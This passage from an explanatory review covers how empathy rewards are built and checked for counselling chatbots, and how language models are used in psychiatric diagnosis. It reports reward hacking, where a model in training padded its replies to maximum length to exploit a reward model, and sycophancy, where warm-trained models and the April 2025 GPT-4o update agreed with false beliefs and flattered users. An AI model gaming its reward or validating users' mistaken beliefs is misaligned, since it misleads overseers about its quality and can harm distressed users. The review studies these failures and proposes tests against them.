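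PERM also helps less when the starting model is good. It raised an older Llama model from 53.8 to 63.3, but a newer Qwen model with only four billion parameters went from 83.1 to 85.7. The newer model scored far higher before any empathy training than the older Qwen model did after it. A developer with a weak model may gain more by switching to a better one than by improving the reward.

### Why a fixed reward for each reply fails in a conversation

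PERM trains only on the client's first message. A warm acknowledgement may be the best reply to that message, but by the sixth the client may want help understanding a quarrel or deciding what to do about it, and another acknowledgement may be an evasion. If the reward gives the same weight to each quality at every turn, it does little to train the model to adapt to this change.

Scoring each reply on its own also undervalues questions, because their benefit comes later. For example, asking about a painful subject may upset the client at first but bring relief three messages later.

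*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han et al., 2026) tested PERM in full conversations with simulated clients. On SentientBench, the benchmark used for RLVER, a model trained with PERM scored 9.6 out of 100, up from 9.1 before training. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, training with PERM lowered the score from 31.9 to 27.3. Part of the gap between PERM and RLVER comes from practice, since RLVER trains with this kind of client. But a reward that taught general skill at supporting people should have produced a larger gain.

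### MICA: rewarding the change a turn brings

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, rewarded each reply for how much it helped the client. They used EMPA, a test with simulated clients in which a model judge keeps track of three needs: to be understood (cognitive), to have one's feelings accepted (affective), and to feel able to act (proactive). The client's state is a point with three coordinates, x, y and z, one for each need. At zero, all three needs are satisfied, so the distance still to go is

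φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

and the reward for turn t is the reduction in that distance:

r_t = φ_(t−1) − φ_t

Suppose a client starts at (6, 7, 6), which is a distance of 11. The model acknowledges the client's feelings well, which reduces the affective need from 7 to 3. The distance falls to 9, so the reward is +2. If the next reply is tactless and returns the affective need to 7, its reward is −2.

A simpler reward that used the distance itself, with shorter distances scoring higher, would credit a reply for progress made earlier in the conversation. A clumsy reply late in a good conversation, which takes the client from 3 back to 4, would score higher than the excellent reply that reduced the distance from 11 to 9. RLVER's emotion score has the same problem when used turn by turn, because it records how the client feels now, not what the last reply changed.

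Rewarding only the immediate change would still penalise the painful question, so MICA also adds up later rewards:

R_t = r_t + 0.95 r_(t+1) + 0.95² r_(t+2) + …

If the question makes things worse by 1 and the next two turns improve them by 3 and 2, its total is −1 + 2.85 + 1.81 = 3.66. A comforting reply that improves things by 1, with no further improvement in later turns, has a total of 1.

Choosing what to compare these totals with is harder. GRPO compares several replies to the same message, but simulated conversations diverge after the first reply, so later replies answer different messages. MICA runs four conversations from the same start and compares each total with those at the same turn in the other conversations. It also compares each turn's immediate change with the changes at every turn in all four conversations, then gives the two results equal weight.

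On EMPA, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.7 before training. It scored 28.2 after training with GRPO on the same rewards summed over each conversation, 50.3 with a simpler method that rewarded each turn, and 58.2 with MICA. Most of the improvement over whole-conversation scoring came from giving each turn its own reward. Using a different model as the training judge changed the final scores by at most 2.7 points.

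The model improved mostly in long conversations. On EQ-Bench, its score rose only from 54.5 to 55.8. MICA also needs a judge that updates the client's three needs after every message. A simulator can supply these updates, but a real client doesn't, and people's needs are rarely easy to put into numbers.

### CARE: changing the criteria from turn to turn

MICA measures progress on the same three needs throughout. Huang, Han and colleagues designed CARE, short for Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution, to decide at each turn what matters most. Before the model replies, a second model reads the conversation, writes criteria for the next reply under cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, and gives each heading a weight. A judge scores the reply on every criterion, and the reward is

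r = w_cog s_cog + w_aff s_aff + w_pro s_pro

where each s is the average score under that heading and the weights add up to 1. All the candidate replies to a message face the same criteria, so the comparison between them is fair.

In one printed case, a client is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who won't help. The weights are 0.30 for cognitive, 0.25 for affective and 0.45 for proactive empathy. The reply is practical but rather cold, and its average scores on the three are 3.5, 2.5 and 3.5 out of 5. Dividing each score by 5 and applying the weights gives a reward of 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.65. In another case, a parent feels to blame for a son's withdrawal, and the weights are 0.45 for affective and 0.25 for proactive empathy. With those weights, the same scores would give 0.61.

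The difference is small, which suggests that the criteria matter more than the weights. An experiment on SentientBench suggests the same. The full method scored 91.4, compared with 64.2 when the criteria changed but the weights were equal, and 41.6 when the weights changed but the six criteria were fixed.

Huang and colleagues used two stages to train the model that writes the criteria. In the first, it imitated 1,500 sets of criteria that another language model had written for supportive conversations. In the second, it learned from 2,800 pairs of replies that three people had voted on, and earned a reward when its criteria led the judge to score the preferred reply higher. After the second stage, the model gave most weight to affective empathy early in a conversation and to cognitive empathy from about the eighth turn.

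On 166 new pairs of replies, the criteria favoured the reply people had preferred in 59% of pairs and the other reply in 29%, with ties in the rest. Without training, the figures were 49% and 37%. Training improved agreement, but the reward still often contradicts the human preferences it is meant to represent.

The scores from model judges are much more impressive. All the methods in this table start from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and CARE replaces the reward in RLVER's training.

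| Training | SentientBench, judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SentientBench, judged by GPT-5.5 | EMPA, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | EMPA, judged by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 31.9 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| PERM | 9.6 | 27.3 | 14.5 | 17.3 |
| RLVER | 46.5 | 65.0 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| MICA | 79.0 | 82.5 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| CARE | 91.4 | 96.5 | 83.5 | 38.4 |

CARE comes first in every column, but its lead on EMPA is 55 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and only 13 with GPT-5.5. EMPA measures the same three kinds of empathy that CARE rewards, which gives CARE an advantage there. When GPT-5.5 judged EQ-Bench3, CARE had the highest overall score of these methods, but its warmth score fell from the untrained model's 9.7 out of 20 to 7.8.

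Fifteen people with a background in psychology also chose among replies from CARE, MICA and RLVER without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they chose CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. So people preferred CARE too, but they chose MICA and RLVER about equally often, even though the two were 32 points apart on SentientBench when DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged them. This may be because MICA is strongest in long conversations, and these people saw only one new reply at a time. Or MICA may have learned to satisfy simulated clients and model judges in ways that people don't notice or value.

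## Checking what an empathy reward teaches

An empathy reward can pick the better of two replies in almost every test and still train a bad model. With only the reward and some labelled replies, developers can check whether the reward agrees with experts, whether it stays accurate on new kinds of data and whether swapping the order of the two replies changes the result. But they have to train a model with the reward to see how the model exploits it and what else the training changes.

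### Agreement with experts

Experts disagree about empathy too, so a developer needs to know how much they agree before comparing a reward with their ratings. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, using 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) and three language models rated the conversations on 21 questions from four rating schemes.

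The researchers measured agreement with *weighted kappa*:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

Here D_observed is the average squared difference between two raters' scores, and D_chance is the average expected if each rater had assigned the same scores at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If D_observed is 1.0 and D_chance is 2.4, κ is 0.58.

That was also the median for pairs of experts across the 21 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, and the crowdworkers' was 0.33. The method slightly favours the model, because the researchers compared it with the middle score of the three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's score. Agreement also differed widely between questions, which the medians don't show.

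| What the raters judged | Experts with each other | Experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
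| Understanding the person's feelings, as one overall rating | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Raters agree most about things they can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. Gemini was worst at recognising when a reply dismissed someone's emotions, which is a serious weakness in a model used to judge counselling. Each scheme covered only 50 conversations, so a few misjudged replies could have lowered Gemini's score a lot, but developers should still test for this weakness specifically.

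The judge is failing on a criterion if it agrees with experts much less than they agree with each other. If the experts disagree among themselves, the criterion is probably too vague to use as a reward. Adding more criteria may not help. In one scheme, experts answered nine separate questions, such as whether the person would feel understood, validated, accepted or cared for, and their answers to most of the questions were correlated. A reward built from those questions would count much the same impression several times.

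Crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered the reply dismissive, but one crowdworker marked it as validating the person's emotions and another as showing understanding. In 48% of the replies that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. A reward trained on such ratings could teach a model to write dismissive replies.

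However, the people who had asked for support agreed more with the crowdworkers. On six questions about how a reply made them feel, their median agreement was 0.33 with the crowdworkers and 0.11 with the experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both groups may simply have been polite. Even so, a judge that matches the experts can assess technique, but its scores may be a poor measure of perceived empathy, as Barrett-Lennard found with outside judges of human therapists.

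### What readers' ratings measure

Many developers rely on ratings from ordinary readers, who often rate AI replies as more empathetic than human ones. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of research on such ratings, reports that people rate AI's wording as more empathetic than human wording, but rate a text lower when they think AI wrote it.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found both effects. Its 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In one experiment, the human writers were volunteers from crisis helplines in Toronto. Readers rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher for compassion on a five-point scale when they didn't know the source, and 0.38 points higher when they did.

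This study measures how a single written reply reads to someone it wasn't meant for. The volunteers were trained to help people by telephone, where they can hear the caller's voice and ask questions. Their written replies are therefore a poor guide to how well they help callers.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the label alone by using only AI-written replies and telling some participants that a human had provided them. Across nine studies, 6,282 people received replies to their own emotional situations. They rated replies labelled as human as more empathetic and supportive, but less so if they suspected that the human had used AI. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feelings and care, which an empathy reward is also likely to encourage.

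The label doesn't always matter this much. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had people rate relationship advice written by humans or GPT-4. The label had no clear effect in their first experiment, but they had to exclude 288 of the 931 participants for failing to recall their instructions correctly, so others may also have paid little attention to the label. The second experiment repeated the label on every page, and the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5 and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08.

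In both experiments, readers rated GPT-4's advice higher for quality and cognitive empathy regardless of how it was labelled, but not higher for emotional empathy. The researchers had chosen the texts that earlier readers found most human-sounding, so typical AI advice might be rated lower.

People's choices also differ from what their ratings would suggest. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a situation and choose whether to receive a reply from a human or from ChatGPT. In three studies, participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, even though they rated the AI replies higher. On a seven-point empathy scale, the AI replies scored 0.83 points higher than those written by undergraduate research assistants, but only 0.18 points higher than those written by crisis volunteers and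 people selected for their empathetic writing.

These ratings don't measure whether a client would feel understood over several conversations. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) points to one reason a client might not. A formula that readers like the first time may not work on a client who has seen it twenty times. A developer who uses such ratings in a reward should show raters whole conversations and the label that clients will see. If a reply no longer rates higher than the alternatives when raters see the label or the rest of the conversation, the original ratings were a poor basis for a reward.

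### New data and swapped answers

Training changes how the model writes, so a reward also has to score replies unlike those it learned from. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echo-N1* while building a companion model for NatureSelect, an AI companion developer.

Their empathy judge is a language model with 32 billion parameters. It reads the conversation, writes out what the user seems to need and picks the better of two replies. To train it, the researchers had another model write replies of varying quality to conversations that human annotators had worked on. The annotators checked these replies, and the researchers paired the best with worse ones. As a comparison, they trained WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters, on the same pairs. WorldPM gives each reply a single score without writing any reasoning.

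The familiar test data came from the same annotators as the training data. In the new data, a different model, Kimi K2, wrote the replies.

| Judge | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| Empathy judge, 32 billion parameters | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Empathy judge, 8 billion parameters | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training as a judge | 77.7% | 56.6% |
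| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a long prompt | 88.8% | 92.0% |

The larger empathy judge's error rate rose from about one in 15 to nearly one in three on new data. Such a steep drop in accuracy is a sign of failure because it suggests the judge has partly learned how the training replies were written rather than what makes a reply empathetic. Training still helped, since the judge did better on the new data than the Qwen model it started from.

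Gemini did best on the new data, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to write and grade replies for the training set. It also needed a prompt thousands of tokens long, and its accuracy fell sharply when they shortened the prompt. They considered the long prompt too slow and expensive for training, which requires thousands of judgments.

A judge that compares two replies may also favour whichever comes first. To check this, Zhang and colleagues showed the judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the replies, and counted an answer as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing scores 25% on this test, and a judge that always picks the first reply scores 0%, although it would score about 50% if it saw each pair only once.

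WorldPM scores each reply separately, so their order can't affect it and guessing would score 50%. This makes the two judges hard to compare. If the empathy judge was right in both orders on 69.0% of the new pairs, its ordinary accuracy could be from 69.0% to 84.5%, depending on how many of the other pairs it got right in one order. WorldPM's 78.3% falls within that range, so it may not have been the better judge on new data. On familiar data, WorldPM was better even if we assume the empathy judge had the highest accuracy its results allow.

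A developer should count how often the judge's choice changes when the order of the two responses is swapped. Frequent changes mean that the judge is responding to position, and a reward based on one order would train the model on that noise. One remedy is to treat pairs where the choice changes as ties.

### Behaviour during training

When the researchers used WorldPM as the reward, the model in training learned to hack it. Within a few steps, its replies grew to the maximum length, whether or not they were useful. The researchers could not have foreseen this from WorldPM's high accuracy.

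In the data used to train WorldPM, the better replies were usually longer. A manual check confirmed that longer replies were often better, so WorldPM could rank most test pairs correctly by relying heavily on length. Training then produced long replies that weren't good.

Suppose a scorer rates a reply's quality from 0 to 5, then adds one point for every 100 words. A 150-word reply with a quality of 5 scores 6.5, and an 80-word reply with a quality of 2 scores 2.8, so the scorer ranks them correctly. But if the model in training writes 1,000 words with a quality of 2, it scores 12. High test accuracy doesn't rule out this problem, because the test contains only existing replies and training pushes the model towards new ones that the scorer overrates.

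Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to make WorldPM harder to exploit. The first was to compare each reply with a fixed *reference answer* and use the probability that the reply is better, as in the Bradley-Terry model:

P = σ(s − s_ref)

Here s and s_ref are the scores of the new reply and the reference. If the good reply above is the reference, the 1,000-word reply gets σ(12 − 6.5) = 0.996. Doubling its length would raise its score by 10 points but its reward by only 0.004. The poor 80-word reply gets only σ(2.8 − 6.5) = 0.02, so the model can still gain a lot by writing enough to beat the reference.

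In the experiment, the hacking began after about 3,000 training samples without reference answers and about 4,000 with them.

The other change was to make the reward 1 if the reply probably beats the reference and 0 otherwise. This removes even the small gain from making a winning reply longer. It also delayed the hacking but didn't end it, because a scorer that overrates length can still give a 1 to a long reply that doesn't beat the reference.

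With the empathy judge as the reward, the score rose steadily and the researchers saw no such hacking. They credit the judge's written reasoning. But this run also used a second reward for sounding human, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

Test accuracy was also misleading for the reward for sounding human. The researchers trained one judge that saw only the reply and another that also saw the conversation. Of the strange replies that had fooled earlier judges, the reply-only judge caught 90.6% and the other just 31.3%. But when they used the reply-only judge in training, the model wrote natural-sounding replies that made no sense in the conversation. Only the judge that saw the conversation was usable. Old hacks are therefore worth testing on, but a judge that recognises them may still miss new ones.

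During training, a developer should track the reward alongside the length of replies, the variety of their wording and the frequency of stock phrases. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to stop and read the replies. People, or a judge not used in training, should also rate samples regularly. If the reward keeps rising while these ratings stay flat or fall, the model is probably hacking the reward.

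Zhang and colleagues saw a similar split when training the empathy judge itself. When they rewarded it only for picking the right reply, its reward quickly levelled off and its accuracy on held-out pairs then fell. They got steady improvement by multiplying two scores:

R = R_process × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, and R_process is a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning. A wrong choice gets no reward, however good the reasoning, and a lucky guess with poor reasoning gets little.

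The finished companion model succeeded in 14 of 30 difficult simulated conversations, while the Qwen model it was built from failed in all 30. But a developer who tested only empathy would have missed a decline in other abilities. On a private test of memory for the conversation, consistency and common sense, the finished model scored 34.6, compared with 45.5 for the Qwen model. The initial fine-tuning had lowered the score to 29.1, and training on the rewards then recovered about a third of the loss.

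### Warmer models make more mistakes

Training a model to sound warm can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies from 1,617 of people's conversations with ChatGPT in a warmer style. The rewritten replies used more empathy, validation and informal language, but were supposed to keep the same meaning and facts. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on them.

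The researchers compared the original and warm models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions.

The researchers also added a personal remark, such as the user saying they felt sad, to some questions and a false belief to others. This table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

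| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with a false belief, a form of sycophancy. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a user asking whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and answered that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

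That summary and the paper's abstract both report that errors increased by 10 to 30 points. The average increase was 7.4 points, so the larger figures apply to particular models and conditions.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to test whether warmth caused the increase in errors. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but errors were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length.

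For the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too, but warmth is the most likely cause.

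Instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect, though smaller and less consistent. Developers who rely on a prompt instead of training should therefore run the same tests.

The study doesn't show that an empathy reward would do the same harm, because it used fine-tuning on rewritten replies rather than a reward. A reward that also penalised errors might avoid the problem. The tests used questions with clear factual answers, mostly in a single message, but much of what a client says in counselling is neither true nor false, and agreeing that a loss is painful isn't sycophancy. The models are also several generations old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

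Still, the effect was largest when users were sad, as many clients will be. Clients also ask factual questions. One might write, "I feel awful, and I think it's safe to stop my antidepressants tonight." Stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, so a kind reply that agrees could do harm. The researchers also found early evidence that warm models were too quick to affirm users who asked for personal advice.

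### How user feedback made GPT-4o sycophantic

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a reward can cause sycophancy in a widely used product. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company recognised that this could affect users' mental health and make them too reliant on the chatbot.

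The GPT-4o update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In its earlier *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI hasn't published the calculation, but a simple weighted sum shows how user feedback can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the user-feedback reward scores the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. If the feedback has a weight of w, the honest reply gets the higher total only when 0.3 is greater than 0.5w, which means w must be below 0.6. Training therefore favours honesty at a weight of 0.5 and flattery at 0.7. Only the weight differs between these cases, so testing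 each reward separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

The thumbs-up button measures something close to perceived empathy, but only at the moment of reading. Someone angry with their sister may approve of a reply that takes their side, then regret the message it led them to send her. The reward usually reflects only their initial approval.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI released the new version even though some testers, who had been told to focus on tone and style, thought it seemed slightly "off". Users in trials had preferred it. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement, and that ChatGPT's memory feature made the problem worse. The user trials could hardly have caught the problem, since they measured much the same short-term approval as the new reward.

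According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, OpenAI also admitted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus. A developer of a counselling model can't make the same excuse, since it should expect this use from the start.

### Rewarding warmth without agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities. PERM's bystander penalty, which lowers the reward for inaccurate replies, is one attempt at the first approach, but its developers didn't test it on clients' false beliefs.

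Warmth could still outweigh an error in a combined score. A stricter option is to give no reward to a reply that endorses a harmful false claim, much as Zhang and colleagues gave their judge no reward for a wrong choice. This requires a reliable way to detect such claims, and a badly designed check could teach the model to avoid factual questions altogether. The developer should therefore also penalise replies that dodge a question the model could answer safely.

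After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people soon regret what a reply encouraged. It helps less when someone stays satisfied with a chatbot that keeps confirming a false belief, even though this agreement can reinforce a delusion.

To test for sycophancy, a developer can collect questions that clients are likely to ask about medication, sleep, alcohol or their legal rights, with answers checked by clinicians or other experts. Each question needs four versions, which are a plain one, one in which the client is sad, one in which the client states a false belief, and one that combines the two. The developer should test the model on all four before and after empathy training, and compare its results with those of a model trained on the same conversations in a neutral style. The model fails if its errors increase and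 the neutral model's don't, especially when the client is sad or mistaken.

The test should also include clients whose beliefs are correct. Otherwise, a model could pass by contradicting everyone, which would be no more accurate and much less kind. Human reviewers should also read the model's corrections to check that they are kind. For example, if a client thinks it is safe to stop antidepressants overnight, the model should say that it may not be and ask what has made the medication hard to keep taking.

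## Using a model to help with psychological diagnosis

Clients often ask a chatbot what is wrong with them, and an agreeable model may simply confirm what they already suspect. Developers also build models to help clinicians by gathering a client's history, scoring an interview or suggesting possible disorders. A model can do one of these tasks well and another badly.

### What a diagnosis of depression needs

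Under DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, a person with major depression has at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks. The nine are low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in appetite or weight, a change in sleep, restless or slowed movement, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration or indecision, and thoughts of death or suicide. One of the five must be low mood or loss of interest, and most must occur nearly every day.

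The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with work, relationships or daily life. The clinician must then rule out other causes, such as an underactive thyroid, a medicine, alcohol or another drug. A past period of mania or hypomania, its milder form, points instead to bipolar disorder, and an antidepressant alone can be the wrong treatment for that. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, has similar requirements.

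| Requirement | What a client can type | What text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Mood, interest, sleep, appetite, guilt, suicidal thoughts | Slowed movement or speech; anything the client hides or hasn't noticed |
| Duration | When it began, how many days a week | Errors of memory |
| Impairment | Missed work, neglected tasks, quarrels | How other people see the change |
| No physical cause | Known illnesses, medicines, bodily symptoms | Whatever an examination or blood test would show |
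| No substance cause | What the client admits to taking | Intoxication, withdrawal, under-reporting |
| No bipolar disorder | Past spells of high energy and little sleep | Spells the client remembers as simply feeling well |

Text is more useful for diagnosis in psychiatry than in most of medicine. Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025) point out in *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders* that psychiatric assessment depends on people's accounts of their experience, while many other fields rely heavily on laboratory tests and imaging. But a psychiatrist also watches the client. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) list judgements that text can't support, such as telling the slowed movement of depression from the flatness and withdrawal of schizophrenia.

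Many of the other gaps depend on what the model asks. A client who feels low now is unlikely to mention that three years ago they slept three hours a night for a fortnight and felt marvellous. If the model doesn't ask about such periods, that is a failure of its questioning rather than a limit of the medium.

### Classifying written cases

In the simplest test, a model receives a finished case description and has to give the diagnosis. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026) reports the results of this test for four 2025 models from OpenAI and Google on 106 teaching cases from a DSM-5-TR casebook. The models found 73% to 82% of the casebook's diagnoses (their *sensitivity*), and 53% to 78% of the diagnoses they gave matched the casebook (their *positive predictive value*).

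The models therefore added more disorders than they missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 257 diagnoses, 133 of them wrong, while OpenAI's o3-pro gave 183, with 48 wrong. A second step reduced the excess by showing the model two of its diagnoses at a time and asking whether one explained the other. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's positive predictive value from 53% to 63% and o3-pro's from 76% to 78%. But the step needs two diagnoses to compare, so it can't reduce a person's diagnoses to none.

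One person in the casebook had no diagnosis, but every model gave at least one. The prompt described each patient as having "one or more" diagnoses, so the models might have done better with a neutral question. A client who asks "Which disorder do I have?" also steers the model towards naming one.

A written case also omits the hardest part of diagnosis, because its author has already asked the questions and chosen the relevant facts. *MentalBench* (2026) found that even then, models struggled to decide whether to commit to one diagnosis or keep several similar ones open, though they answered direct questions about DSM-5 well.

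### Scoring interview transcripts

A transcript is closer to practice because it contains vague answers and irrelevant talk. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), ten models and 108 clinicians assessed three simulated interviews, one each for depression, mania and schizophrenia. They rated 100 features of a person's mental state, such as slowed thinking, but did not make a diagnosis.

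The Central Institute of Mental Health's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* reports 72% accuracy for the best two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 68% for the clinicians. The clinicians had video and sound, while the models had only text. However, most of the clinicians were early in their careers, and the study used only three interviews, too few to show how either group would do with other patients. The clinicians' errors more often came from guessing with incomplete information, whereas the language model's more often came from marking a feature as impossible to assess.

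Language models can be accurate on average but still disagree about individuals. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different prompts, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". Each scored the same 189 interviews, and Lin compared the results with participants' own answers to the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire on which a score of 10 or more counts as a positive screen.

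Lin used the *area under the curve* (AUC) to measure how well each rater ranked people. This is the probability that the rater scores a randomly chosen person with a positive screen above a randomly chosen person without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The median AUC was 0.75. Yet pairs of raters that both reached 0.70 disagreed, on average, about the screening result for 40% of participants.

The main reason is that AUC ignores where the scores lie. If a rater adds five points to everyone, the ranking stays the same but many more people cross the threshold. Two models in Lin's study had almost the same AUC but would give a clinic very different lists:

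| Per 100 people, 30 with a positive PHQ-8 | AUC | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 80 | 29 | 51 | 1 |

Trivial choices, such as how the answers were lettered, also moved the threshold. When "A" meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points. The models were mostly small and older, but the larger ones ranked people better without being better calibrated. The PHQ-8 is a screening form, so even perfect agreement with it would not amount to diagnosis.

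### Conducting the interview

*Beyond Empathy* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes PsyLLM, a model intended to combine counselling with diagnostic reasoning. The researchers collected client messages from Reddit posts and two counselling datasets. For each message, a language model wrote out reasoning based on DSM or ICD criteria and schools of therapy, and then a reply. The researchers filtered out incomplete or inconsistent examples and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 18,852 conversations, so that it writes its reasoning before its reply.

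Five psychology graduate students rated replies for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety, giving PsyLLM 0.60 out of 1 overall and GPT-4o 0.54. Nobody checked whether PsyLLM's diagnoses were right, and no licensed clinician validated the model.

The training data also gives the model little to reason from. The average conversation has fewer than three exchanges, with about 220 word fragments in a client's message and nearly 1,600 in the reasoning. Such short conversations can rarely establish how long the symptoms have lasted, whether a physical illness explains them and whether the client has ever been manic. A model trained to write long diagnostic reasoning from them may learn to fill in details it hasn't asked about.

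Leaving the diagnostic criteria out of the data lowered the overall score from 0.78 to 0.74. This is weak evidence that the criteria helped, because the fully trained model's score ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 across the paper's experiments.

Schmidgall and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained a model on the interview itself. They generated 48,243 patients with a language model and had another model play them. The simulated patient reveals some facts only if the interviewer has built rapport and asks the right question, so both empathy and questioning help the model reach a diagnosis. A model judge then scores the whole interview. In the automated tests, the score before penalties was

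R = (3M + 3D + 2A + 2P + N) / 11

where M is management (including urgency and treatment), D is diagnosis, A is alliance and communication, P is the psychiatric history, and N is the quality of the notes. Each runs from 0 to 1. A model with perfect rapport and nothing else would score only 2/11, or 0.18. The training reward also gave diagnosis and management about half the weight, with large penalties for safety failures.

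To test the trained model, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios. The trained model and the original, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each conducted one interview per scenario, using the same prompt. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview. They scored the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 pairs, and rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68% of interviews, compared with 33% for the original.

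These are large improvements, but no human clinician conducted the interviews for comparison. The psychiatrists may also have presented symptoms more neatly than real patients would. The trained model recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 47% of cases. It left out at least one critical question in 61% of 127 fully simulated interviews, down from 97% before training.

Results from simulated patients and from psychiatrists both showed that training had helped overall, but the scenarios in which it helped most were almost unrelated between the two (a correlation of 0.09). Simulated patients can therefore help a developer compare versions of a model, but they aren't a reliable way to find out which kinds of client it serves badly.

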